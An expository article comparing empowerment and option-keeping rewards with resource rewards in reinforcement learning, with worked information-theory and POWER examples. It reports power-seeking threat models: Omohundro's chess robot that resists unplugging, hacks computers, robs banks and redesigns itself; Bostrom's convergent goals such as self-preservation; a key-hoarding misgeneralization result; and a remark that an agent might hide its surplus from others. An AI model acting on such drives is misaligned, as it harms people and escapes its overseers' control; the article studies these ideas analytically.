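# Empowerment and option-keeping rewards compared with resource accumulation

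## What are option-keeping rewards and resource rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. The reward usually tracks some task, such as a game score, but some researchers give the agent an option-keeping reward, which grows with the number or variety of futures the agent can still bring about. The best-known version is empowerment, which three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced in 2005. A resource reward simply grows in proportion to how much energy, material or money the agent holds or gains. Many writers expect an agent with an option-keeping reward to behave much like one with a resource reward, because having more resources usually lets an agent do more. Whether they are right matters to people who want to train agents on empowerment,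 and to people who worry that capable AI systems will gather resources at human expense.

### States, actions and rewards

The state of a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat includes its position, its battery charge, which doors are open, and where the dust lies. The robot can take actions such as rolling forward, turning, or docking to charge. The current state and action determine the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. After each step, the robot receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each patch of floor cleaned. It learns by adjusting its policy to make the total reward as high as it can.

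A point next week may count for less in that total than a point now. A discount factor, a number between zero and one, reduces each reward according to how many steps away it is. With a factor of 0.9, a point counts as 0.9 if it is one step away, 0.81 if it is two steps away, and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away. A robot with a low discount factor cleans whatever is nearest and may well run its battery flat, while one with a factor close to one stops to recharge, even though charge itself earns no points, because the cleaning it can do afterwards still counts for nearly full value.

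Points for a clean floor are an extrinsic reward because someone wrote the reward to fit a task they had in mind. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own situation. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. The definition for a machine has to be more mechanical. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an intrinsic reward use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden facts about the environment.

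Many intrinsic rewards favour novelty or learning, for example by rewarding observations that the agent failed to predict. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that empowerment is not a method for exploration. An agent that already has many options scores well on empowerment even if it knows little about its surroundings, whereas a curiosity reward would encourage it to explore.

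### Resources as a means and as an end

The prediction that capable agents will gather resources comes from a separate literature, in which agents get no reward for resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through the case of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it protects itself against unplugging. It also acquires computing power, which it needs to search for moves, and money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors. If its goal gives no weight to the harm, it gets these by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also makes its search algorithms more efficient and eventually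 redesigns itself to play better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 in terms that most later writers have adopted. He defined a convergent instrumental goal as a means that raises an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a list drawn from the wider literature that also includes information and, as a separate entry from resources, keeping one's options open. Tarsney then remarks that many if not all of the entries fit under the general heading of power. Grouping them this way makes it easy to overlook the difference between resources and options.

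An agent will not necessarily pursue something that is useful to it. Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to Bostrom's definition in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Whether people pursue wealth or power also depends on the amount. Most people want their monthly pay, far fewer would seriously harm others to gain great wealth, and almost nobody seeks control of the whole world.

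A resource reward closes both gaps by definition. If money itself earns the reward, nobody has to argue that the agent will pursue money because it is useful, and no other goal sets a point at which the agent has enough. The reward also changes what the agent does with the money. Omohundro's chess robot values funds only for the books and tutors they buy, and Omohundro expects such a system to make every joule count towards its goal. If the reward were attached to the robot's bank balance instead, the robot would have a reason not to buy the books.

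A maze game called Keys and Chests shows the same thing on a small scale. The agent picks up keys, and each chest it opens uses up one key. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce in those mazes, so collecting every key was close to the best strategy. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent's behaviour fitted the rule "collect as many keys as possible", with an occasional visit to a chest. It now pursued keys for their own sake instead of as a means to open chests. Thorstad objects that examples like this one rely on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. This is a good objection to large conclusions about AI takeover, although a system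 that can explain a mistake may still make it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game with a second reward function that gives points for keys as well as chests, which makes it partly a resource reward. With three keys and ten chests in the maze, the two functions reward nearly the same play. An agent that gets points for keys picks them up somewhat too early but still goes on to the chests. With ten keys and three chests, however, it makes long detours to every key it can reach, although it can use only three.

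### What each reward measures

A resource is something an agent holds in some quantity and uses up or exchanges to make other outcomes possible. Keys, battery charge and money are examples. The amount the agent holds is its stock. A resource reward grows in proportion to the stock held or gained, so the tenth key adds as much reward as the first.

An option-keeping reward increases with the number or variety of futures the agent can bring about within a set number of steps, called the horizon. Empowerment uses information to measure how much the agent's choice of actions could determine what it then observes. The founding paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), gives the limiting cases. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has no control over the world. If the agent can reliably bring about two states that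 it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from.

That definition doesn't include resources, and the two rewards can rank the same situations in opposite orders. A resource reward would be higher when the vacuum cleaner is shut in a cupboard with a full battery, even though it can go almost nowhere. An option-keeping reward would be higher when it is in the hall with half the charge and every door open, because it can reach many more places.

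The two rewards also differ in what a designer has to specify. To reward a robot for keeping its battery charged, the designer must say which reading is the battery and that more is better. Aubret and colleagues cite a strict definition from Oudeyer and Kaplan, under which an intrinsic reward cannot depend on what the observations mean. A resource reward doesn't meet this definition, though it can seem intrinsic because the battery level is a fact about the robot's own situation. The inventors of empowerment wanted a measure that would meet it. Salge and colleagues call empowerment universal, and the same calculation covers all their examples: money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. If an agent rewarded for empowerment gathers money, it does so because of how money works in its world, and nobody had to name money as the goal.

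### Why the two look alike

Arguments for empowerment have used wealth as an example from the start. Klyubin and colleagues began their case by observing that people and even states strive for money, power and control. They wrote that a high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates and that a rich person can take part in more activities. Their rule of thumb for anyone who does not know what to do is to choose actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control. They end the paper by summing up empowerment as advice to keep one's options open, other things being equal.

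Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treated a bacterium's nutrients, a chimpanzee's status and a person's bank balance as measures of the options each has. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no bottle to open, and whether one would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, free than imprisoned. They suggest that the preferred answers have "preparedness" in common, which empowerment attempts to quantify. Aubret and colleagues explain the concept by saying that a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, list resource gathering, survival and changes to the environment as behaviours that earlier theory predicts from empowerment maximization.

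These examples show less than they seem to. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, and it is better to be richer if one gets the extra money without giving anything up. But an agent that has to gather its resources gives up something, such as time or a good position, and the examples don't show when that trade is worth making. They also mix things that come in amounts and can be saved or spent, such as money, with things that can't, such as freedom from prison. The pairs don't settle whether a rich prisoner has more options than a poor person at liberty, though most people would have an answer. Even if more money always means more options, we would still know almost nothing about how many more. A first corkscrew, for example, lets its owner open a bottle, but a tenth adds very little.

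### Three senses of power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that debates about power-seeking AI conflate three meanings of the word "power".

Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control things that are valuable to humanity. The President of the United States, who can move money and goods around and direct other people, has more of it than anyone else. Levinstein and Rushing count influence over people's decisions as a resource, even though no agent holds it as a stock. They exclude things that might matter a great deal to some agent but don't affect humanity's fate, such as a moon of Jupiter.

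Goal robust power is an agent's ability to reach a fixed goal in an unpredictable world. If two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of this power because they can still get there if the bus breaks down. An agent can also gain this power through the order of its actions, without starting with more money. A traveller who tries the train first can still fall back on a taxi, but one who starts with the taxi has given up the train.

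Goal agnostic power is power as judged by an observer who does not know what the agent wants. An agent has it to the extent that it is well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals. Money provides more of this power than the presidency does. Being president hinders anyone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press, and Levinstein and Rushing note that most people would take an easy $10 million while many would actively avoid becoming president. Money is still limited, because acquiring it can interfere with other goals. A great mathematician will cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she may refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich because that would take time away from mathematics.

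Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek robustness. They take no position on whether this leads to control of resources, since that depends on the goal and on what else the agent can do. For a system built to calculate the digits of π, keeping a healthy economy producing chips might be safer than seizing the chip factories.

A resource reward corresponds to the first of these meanings, but covers only what the agent itself holds. Goal agnostic power is the closest match for an option-keeping reward, but the fit is loose. The observer in Levinstein and Rushing's account gives more weight to goals the agent is likely to have, such as calories or status, while a plain count of futures weights them all equally, including futures nobody would want. Robustness fits less well because it requires a fixed goal outside the reward, and an agent trained on options alone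 has none.

An agent rewarded only for its options might end up seeking control of resources. This could take the form of accumulation, which is raising the stock, or hoarding, which is holding more than the agent could use within the horizon. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's battery drains by one per cent a minute and its option-keeping reward covers the next twenty minutes. At five per cent charge, the robot can drive for only five of those minutes, so charging lets it reach more of the flat, and we would expect some accumulation. At twenty per cent, it can already reach anywhere within twenty minutes' drive. A resource reward would still keep it on the dock until the battery was full. The effect of an option-keeping reward at twenty per cent is less clear, because the robot will still be earning that reward an hour from now, and charge stored now will still give it more options then.

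## How can keeping options open be measured?

How a designer measures options partly determines whether the vacuum cleaner should stay on its dock at twenty per cent charge. The simplest measure is the number of places it can reach, but that ignores how reliably it gets there and whether it can stay. Two other measures are meant to improve on this count. Empowerment measures options in bits of information, while POWER averages the best results an agent could get under many different reward functions.

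### Information and channel capacity

Suppose the robot is in a hall with a bedroom on the left and a kitchen on the right, and it turns one way or the other. Before it moves, we are uncertain which room it will end up in. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of ending up in room s. Two equally likely rooms give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one of two rooms has a 90 per cent chance, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The entropy is zero if the outcome is certain.

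Mutual information is the amount of this uncertainty that disappears once we know which action the robot took:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is how uncertain we still are about the room once we know the action. The quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how much we learn about the action from knowing the room.

Mutual information depends on the robot's habits. If it always turns left, we learn nothing from its action, because the outcome was never in doubt, and the mutual information is zero. If it turns left nine times in ten, we get 0.47 bits, and if it turns each way equally often we get the full bit. Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the highest mutual information that any mix of actions could produce:

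C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The channel capacity of a noisy telephone line is the most information it can carry, regardless of how people use it. In *A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, another paper from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's body and surroundings as the line. The agent's action is the signal sent, and what the agent later observes is the signal received.

Capacity also avoids counting duplicate actions twice. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, give the case of three options, two of which always lead to the same state. Choosing among the three at random yields 0.92 bits. Choosing the first option half the time yields the maximum of 1 bit, however the agent divides the other half between the two duplicates. One bit corresponds to two distinct options.

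### Empowerment over several steps

One step is often too short to show much about a situation, so the usual definition covers a sequence of n actions, where n is the horizon. From a starting state s,

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where Sₙ is what the agent's sensors read after the last action.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final observation, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about it. Empowerment is then the highest possible entropy of the final observation. Entropy is highest when every reachable observation is equally likely, so empowerment equals the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps.

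Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences. On an open floor, these end in only 61 different cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.9 bits. From the end of a long blind corridor, they end in only six cells, which gives 2.6 bits. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent can reach 221 cells on an open floor, but its empowerment rises only to 7.8 bits. Klyubin and colleagues point out that empowerment on a plain grid grows only logarithmically with the horizon, and that it jumps when the horizon is first long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent can move.

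Empowerment counts two outcomes as different only if the agent can distinguish them. Turning a page with the left hand or the right is one option to an agent that sees only the page, but two to an agent that also feels its hands. Similarly, if you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any result, that control doesn't count towards your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could detect it. The designer therefore has to choose the observed variables, the features of the world over which to compute empowerment. For example, two futures that differ only in the vacuum cleaner's battery charge count as separate only if it reads its battery gauge as well as its position.

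### Unreliable actions

Now suppose the hall floor is slippery. The robot reaches the room it steers for 90 per cent of the time and slides into the other one 10 per cent of the time. The two actions are mirror images of each other, so the best mix uses them equally, and each room is then equally likely. That gives H(S) = 1 bit. Once we know the action, we are still unsure whether the robot slipped:

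H(S | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. A one-in-ten chance of error has removed almost half of the one bit that fully reliable actions would give. At 75 per cent reliability only 0.19 bits remain, and at 50 per cent the robot has no empowerment, although it still has two actions and two rooms. Adding a third action that takes it to a random room would not increase empowerment, because the mix of actions that maximises the information would never include it.

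Empowerment also depends on how actions fail. If a failed action always leaves the robot in the hall, its empowerment is 0.9 bits instead of 0.53, because its final position never indicates the wrong action.

A robot with its steering wired backwards, which ends up in the wrong room 90 per cent of the time, also scores 0.53 bits because its actions determine the outcome just as well as before. Empowerment measures how far the agent can determine what happens, regardless of which room it is meant to reach.

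When the actions aren't symmetrical, the best mix is harder to find. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with all actions equally likely. It then raises the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome, and repeats this step until the capacity stops changing.

### Open loop and closed loop

The n-step formula is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and can't adjust it along the way. This can greatly understate how much control an agent has. Suppose a robot first rolls at random into one of two rooms and then chooses a door. In one room the left door leads to the garden and the right door to the street, and in the other room the doors are swapped. If the robot has to choose its door in advance, it reaches the garden half the time whatever it chooses, so its empowerment is zero. If it can see which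 room it is in before choosing, it can reliably reach either place, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Closed-loop empowerment includes this control by letting later actions depend on earlier observations.

The mathematics then has to separate influence from reaction. If a robot copies a lamp that flashes at random, its actions and the flashes share a lot of information, but the robot isn't controlling the lamp. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, solved the problem with directed information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, take the same approach. At each step, directed information counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, given all the earlier observations:

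I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

For the robot copying the lamp, this is zero. The information that actions and observations share is the sum of the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions. Closed-loop empowerment is the greatest influence of actions on observations that any way of behaving could produce.

Salge and colleagues expected the choice between open and closed loop to matter little in most scenarios. Gregor and colleagues built a gridworld where it matters a great deal. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. On half of them only left and right are safe, and on the other half only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it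 is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square is very small, and it falls as the horizon grows from one step to six, so an agent maximizing it would stay in the corridor. An agent trained on a closed-loop version learned to move throughout the square. Gregor and colleagues designed this world to make the difference large, so we can't infer from it how often the difference would matter elsewhere.

### Having options and using them

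Because capacity takes the maximum over all mixes of actions, empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent does. Belikov describes it as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. The mutual information that a particular policy produces is a lower bound on empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore looks for states where it could do many things, whether or not it does any of them.

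Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, a distinction they credit to Capdepuy. Effective empowerment is measured for a given set of policies, which they call skills. The agent picks a skill at random and follows it, and effective empowerment is the mutual information between the chosen skill and a state the agent later visits. It is high if we can tell from that state which skill the agent was using. The potential empowerment of a state is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve starting from that state.

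Potential and effective empowerment lead to different behaviour. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to a mountain's peak, where many trails start, and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment sets off down a different trail each time. Similarly, rewarding the vacuum cleaner for potential empowerment favours saving charge that would give it options later, while rewarding it for effective empowerment favours using the charge to visit different rooms. Most learning algorithms that work in large environments train for something close to effective empowerment, even when their inventors just call it empowerment.

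### POWER

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Each reward function R stands for one possible goal, and a state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well on average across many of them:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the highest total reward, discounted by γ, that an agent could get from state s if R were its reward function. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

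Suppose we draw the reward for each state independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is and collect the same reward r at every step, so its discounted total is r / (1 − γ). To get POWER, we subtract the first r, which leaves rγ / (1 − γ), then multiply by (1 − γ) / γ, which leaves r. Since r averages 1/2, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, even though the agent has no choices there.

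If the agent can choose between two rooms and stay in the one it picks, it picks the room with the higher reward under each reward function. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the POWER of this state is 2/3. With three rooms it is 3/4, and with k rooms it is k / (k + 1). One-step empowerment is 0 bits for the dead end, 1 bit for two rooms and 1.58 bits for three. Both measures rise by less with each extra room, but POWER stays below 1, while empowerment has no upper limit.

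POWER also accounts for delay. Turner compares a choice between two lasting states now with a choice among three after one step of waiting. The immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3, while the delayed one has 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor, because the agent has no control over the waiting step. Waiting therefore gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

### Turner's objections to empowerment

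Measuring empowerment requires choosing a horizon, and Turner objects that this choice is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. Three small environments, described here as floor plans, show what can go wrong.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two side rooms. It must move at every step, and from either room it can only return to the hall. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be in the hall, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however long the horizon is, whereas POWER converges to a single value as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

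In the other two environments, the robot spends one step in a left or right corridor and then stays permanently in a left or right room. In the first flat, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, while in the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment is the same in the two flats at every horizon, because after one step the robot can be in either of two corridors, and after that in either of two rooms. But the second flat gives the robot more control. If the left corridor and the right room each carry a reward, the robot can collect both in the second flat but has to choose between them in the first. With uniform rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, the POWER of the starting state is about 0.62 in the first flat and 0.67 in the second.

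Turner concedes that a different version of empowerment could handle these cases, for example by measuring information about the whole path instead of the end point. The second flat allows four paths and the first only two, so the second would score 2 bits and the first 1 bit. The discounted version that Ji and colleagues use also gives the side-room robot a single value, but it doesn't distinguish between the two flats. Turner prefers POWER because its definition already uses optimal value, the quantity that reinforcement learning agents try to maximize, so it suits their environments better. These are good reasons to reject the simple n-step formula, but weaker reasons to reject empowerment altogether.

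One problem with POWER is that it assumes the agent acts optimally. It seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some choice of ticket would win. Turner illustrates this by comparing two situations in which an agent has an astronomical number of actions. In the first, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to one final state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards and a discount factor near 1, the second situation has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. In practice, an agent that learns by trial and error will never find the two rare actions, which leaves it with only 1/2 in the second situation. Turner proposes replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best one the agent knows. Gregor and colleagues similarly measure empowerment by counting only the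 options that an agent can learn to use.

### Options and goals

Unlike empowerment, POWER includes goals in its definition. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) work out how empowerment relates to the ability to achieve goals in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their model, a robot assists a person without knowing which of several possible goals the person has. They measure the person's individual power by the probability of attaining each goal if the person were pursuing it. They measure the person's empowerment in closed-loop form over the whole path of states.

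The link between the two is goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the path that results. The paper proves a chain of inequalities:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

If a person reliably attains whichever of four separate goals they have, an observer can tell which goal it was, so the path carries at least 2 bits of information about the goal. The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't carry more information about the goal than the actions pass on. That amount can't exceed the channel capacity, which is the person's empowerment, so their empowerment must be at least 2 bits. If they sometimes fail, Fano's inequality gives a lower minimum.

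A person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one arrangement, a robot blocks all four goals but gives the person a board with seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any one of the goals with certainty. The person can attain one of four goals at one of three steps or do nothing, so there are 13 possible paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

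Goal revelation isn't a safe substitute. If the robot rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal brings about a different one, an observer can still work out what the person wanted, but the person never gets it. In an example with two goals and 90 per cent reliability, revelation stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, while the chance of success drops from 90 per cent to zero. This result assumes that the person keeps acting as before, since someone who noticed the swap could press the other button.

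Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, where every possible outcome was someone's goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. Picking one of the 50 states at random would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper's comparison of this result to a coin flip is too harsh. Empowerment is a fairly good guide to goals when every outcome matters to someone. The switchboard does badly because it offers outcomes that nobody wants.

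### Where empowerment leads an agent

Researchers had long noticed that empowerment tends to be high in central places, such as the middle of a room, but had not proved a general connection. Ji and colleagues prove one. They use potential empowerment in closed-loop form and read the agent's state at a random stopping time, which the discount factor sets. Each policy then gives a distribution over the states where the agent might be at that time. From a given starting state, the agent can produce some of these distributions and not others. The theorem equates potential empowerment with the radius of the set it can produce:

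E(s) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q)

Here p ranges over the distributions the agent can produce, and q can be any distribution over states. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily we could tell that observations came from p rather than q. The optimal q is the centre of the set, and empowerment is the divergence from that centre to the farthest p. An agent that maximizes empowerment goes where its possible futures differ most, which may not be the middle of the map.

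In one gridworld, the agent needs a key from the top of a hallway to enter some areas. It fetches the key first and then goes to the centre of the room. In another, a wall with a narrow door splits the grid in two. With a discount factor of 0.5, empowerment is high both at the door and in the middle of each side. With 0.95, it is highest around the door, where going left or right most affects how soon the agent reaches any given place.

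Ji and colleagues then ask whether such an agent is well prepared for a task it learns about later. They assign every state a random reward, with no state favoured in advance, and let the agent choose the best of the skills it already has. If the number of states is finite, the average reward the agent can get is at least a fixed multiple of the mutual information between its skills and its later states. More empowerment therefore raises the minimum average reward the agent is guaranteed to be able to get. This partly confirms Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that empowerment would help an agent with a range of goals.

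This is only a minimum, however, and an agent with less empowerment may still be better prepared. Suppose a robot can choose between two rooms and reaches the chosen one 95 per cent of the time, otherwise slipping into the other. It has 0.71 bits of empowerment. A second robot can choose among three rooms but reaches the chosen one only 80 per cent of the time, ending up in each of the others 10 per cent of the time. It has 0.66 bits. If the robots stay where they land and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the POWER of the first robot's starting position is 0.65 and that of the second is 0.675. The second robot does better on average because the chance that a third room is better outweighs the extra slips. Ji and colleagues give a similar example and explain that expected reward changes in direct proportion to the probability of reaching a state, whereas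 information depends on how easily we can tell outcomes apart.

The guarantee fails completely in two cases. If positions are continuous, an agent may be able to reach an unlimited number of distinguishable points inside a tiny area. Its empowerment then has no upper limit, but if rewards change smoothly from place to place, all those points are worth nearly the same. The guarantee also fails if the rewards that matter depend on something the agent doesn't control, as in the switchboard example, however much empowerment it has over everything else.

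None of these formulas contains a term for resources, so energy, money or keys change the result only through what they let the agent bring about or observe. Abel and colleagues introduce empowerment with the example of a car, which is more empowered with a full tank than an empty one because it can go to more places. But if half a tank is enough for every trip within the horizon, and the fuel gauge isn't among the observed variables, filling the tank past half doesn't increase the car's empowerment.

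## How much is one more unit of a resource worth under each reward?

Under a resource reward, the hundredth coin is worth as much as the first, whereas under an option-keeping reward, another coin is worth only what it adds to the futures the agent can bring about. It may add nothing, just as more fuel adds nothing once a car has enough for every trip it could make within the horizon. Extra coins can't reduce empowerment as long as the agent can ignore them without penalty, but each one often adds less than the one before.

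### When more can't hurt

Suppose two agents differ only in that one holds m coins and the other holds more. Free disposal is the assumption that the richer agent can always act as if it held only m coins, without losing time or anything else. Under that assumption, the richer agent has at least as much empowerment as the poorer one.

The proof starts with the mix of action sequences that gives the poorer agent its full empowerment, E(m) bits. The richer agent can carry out every one of those sequences with the same effects. If it throws its surplus away, it ends up with the same observations as the poorer agent. If it sets the surplus aside, its stock reads higher by a fixed amount, which we can subtract. Either way, it can tell apart any outcomes the poorer agent could, so the mix still carries E(m) bits. The richer agent's empowerment is the maximum over all the mixes it could use, including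 this one, so it can't be lower than E(m). The argument also holds when actions are unreliable, and it works for closed-loop empowerment if we replace action sequences with policies.

The proof doesn't guarantee any gain. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes a test case with only one available action, where empowerment is zero at every horizon, and more money would not change that. The proof also compares agents that already hold their coins, so it doesn't show whether collecting coins is worth a detour.

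In practice, an agent often can't ignore a surplus without losing options. A robot carrying a heavy spare battery may be unable to climb the stairs, and if it can't put the battery down, it can no longer reach the upper floor. Other people can also react to wealth. If a robber takes everything from anyone who carries more than ten coins, an agent that picks up an eleventh coin loses all the options its money gave it. A welfare benefit that stops when savings pass a limit has a similar but milder effect. To keep its options in these cases, the agent would have to hide or get rid of the surplus before anyone reacted to it.

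Storage caps can reduce empowerment too. Suppose a box holds at most three coins, the agent observes only how many are in it, and at each step the agent can add a coin or wait. With two coins in the box, the next observation can be two or three, so the agent has one bit of empowerment over one step. With three coins, the next observation is three whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero. If the agent could also take coins out, its empowerment would not be zero when the box was full.

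Finally, the surplus can hide the results of the agent's actions. Scales that are accurate to one per cent will show the difference between nine coins and ten, but not between 999 and 1,000. The agent can then preserve its empowerment by throwing the surplus away, but not by leaving it unused on the same scales.

### Counting what coins can buy

To see how fast empowerment grows with the stock of a resource, we need to know which actions that stock allows. Tsiokos specifies how much of the resource each action uses and allows only action sequences whose total use fits within the starting budget. Feasible empowerment is the channel capacity over those sequences. A larger budget adds sequences without removing any, so it can't lower feasible empowerment, provided it doesn't change what the actions do.

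In a simple example, a shop sells apples and pears for one coin each. The agent can buy at most one item per step, and after three steps it observes how many of each it has. There is one possible outcome with no coins, three with one coin (nothing, an apple or a pear), six with two coins and ten with three. Empowerment is therefore 0, 1.58, 2.58 and 3.32 bits, respectively. A fourth coin adds nothing, because the agent has no time to spend it.

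The fourth coin adds no empowerment over three steps because the horizon is too short to use it. Over four steps, it would raise the number of combinations from ten to fifteen and add 0.58 bits. Observing the order of purchases would increase empowerment for stocks of two or more coins, but the fourth coin would still add nothing over three steps.

If a donation box replaces the shop, the agent can put in any number of its coins in a single step, and it then observes how many it gave. With m coins it can give anything from zero to m, so it has m + 1 possible outcomes and log₂(m + 1) bits of empowerment. Empowerment keeps growing as the agent gains coins, but more and more slowly. The first coin adds a whole bit, the fourth adds 0.32 bits and the hundredth adds 0.014. Once the agent has many coins, it must roughly double its stock to gain one more bit.

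POWER levels off even faster. If the agent permanently keeps the outcome it chooses, choosing among m + 1 outcomes is like choosing among m + 1 rooms, so its POWER with uniform rewards is (m + 1) / (m + 2).

| Coins held | Resource reward | Shop, three steps (bits) | Donation box (bits) | Donation box (POWER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
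| 3 | 3 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.32 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.32 | 6.66 | 0.99 |

Empowerment grows slowly as coins accumulate, but an agent that maximizes it exactly will still take another coin if doing so loses it nothing elsewhere. At the donation box, an agent with a million coins gains about 1.4 millionths of a bit from one more. A real learning system would probably not detect such a small difference among the errors in its estimates. The slowdown matters more when taking coins reduces empowerment elsewhere. If each further coin loses the agent a tenth of a bit, it stops at thirteen coins, whereas a pure resource reward gives it no reason to stop.

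Extra money also adds more bits when there are more kinds of things to spend it on. If the donation box had ten slots for ten different causes, a hundred coins would give 45 bits instead of 6.66, and a second hundred would add nearly ten bits instead of one.

In the shop, an agent rewarded for potential empowerment has 3.32 bits with three coins and 2.58 after spending one on an apple. Unless the apple opens up new options, the agent gets more reward by never buying anything. Similarly, the chess robot with a reward attached to its bank balance had a reason not to buy books. Unlike that robot, the agent in the shop could spend a fourth coin without losing reward, because it would still have three left.

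### Thresholds and average budgets

An extra unit can add more empowerment than the units before it. If the only thing for sale is a taxi ride that costs ten coins, the first nine coins add nothing and the tenth adds one bit, because the agent can now choose between riding and staying. Another coin is therefore worth more to an agent with nine coins than to one with none.

The threshold disappears if the budget is an average over many occasions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines a curve of the highest empowerment an agent can have at each limit on its expected energy use. An average of one coin per occasion would let the agent take the taxi one time in ten, which is worth 0.47 bits. An average of five coins already gives the full bit.

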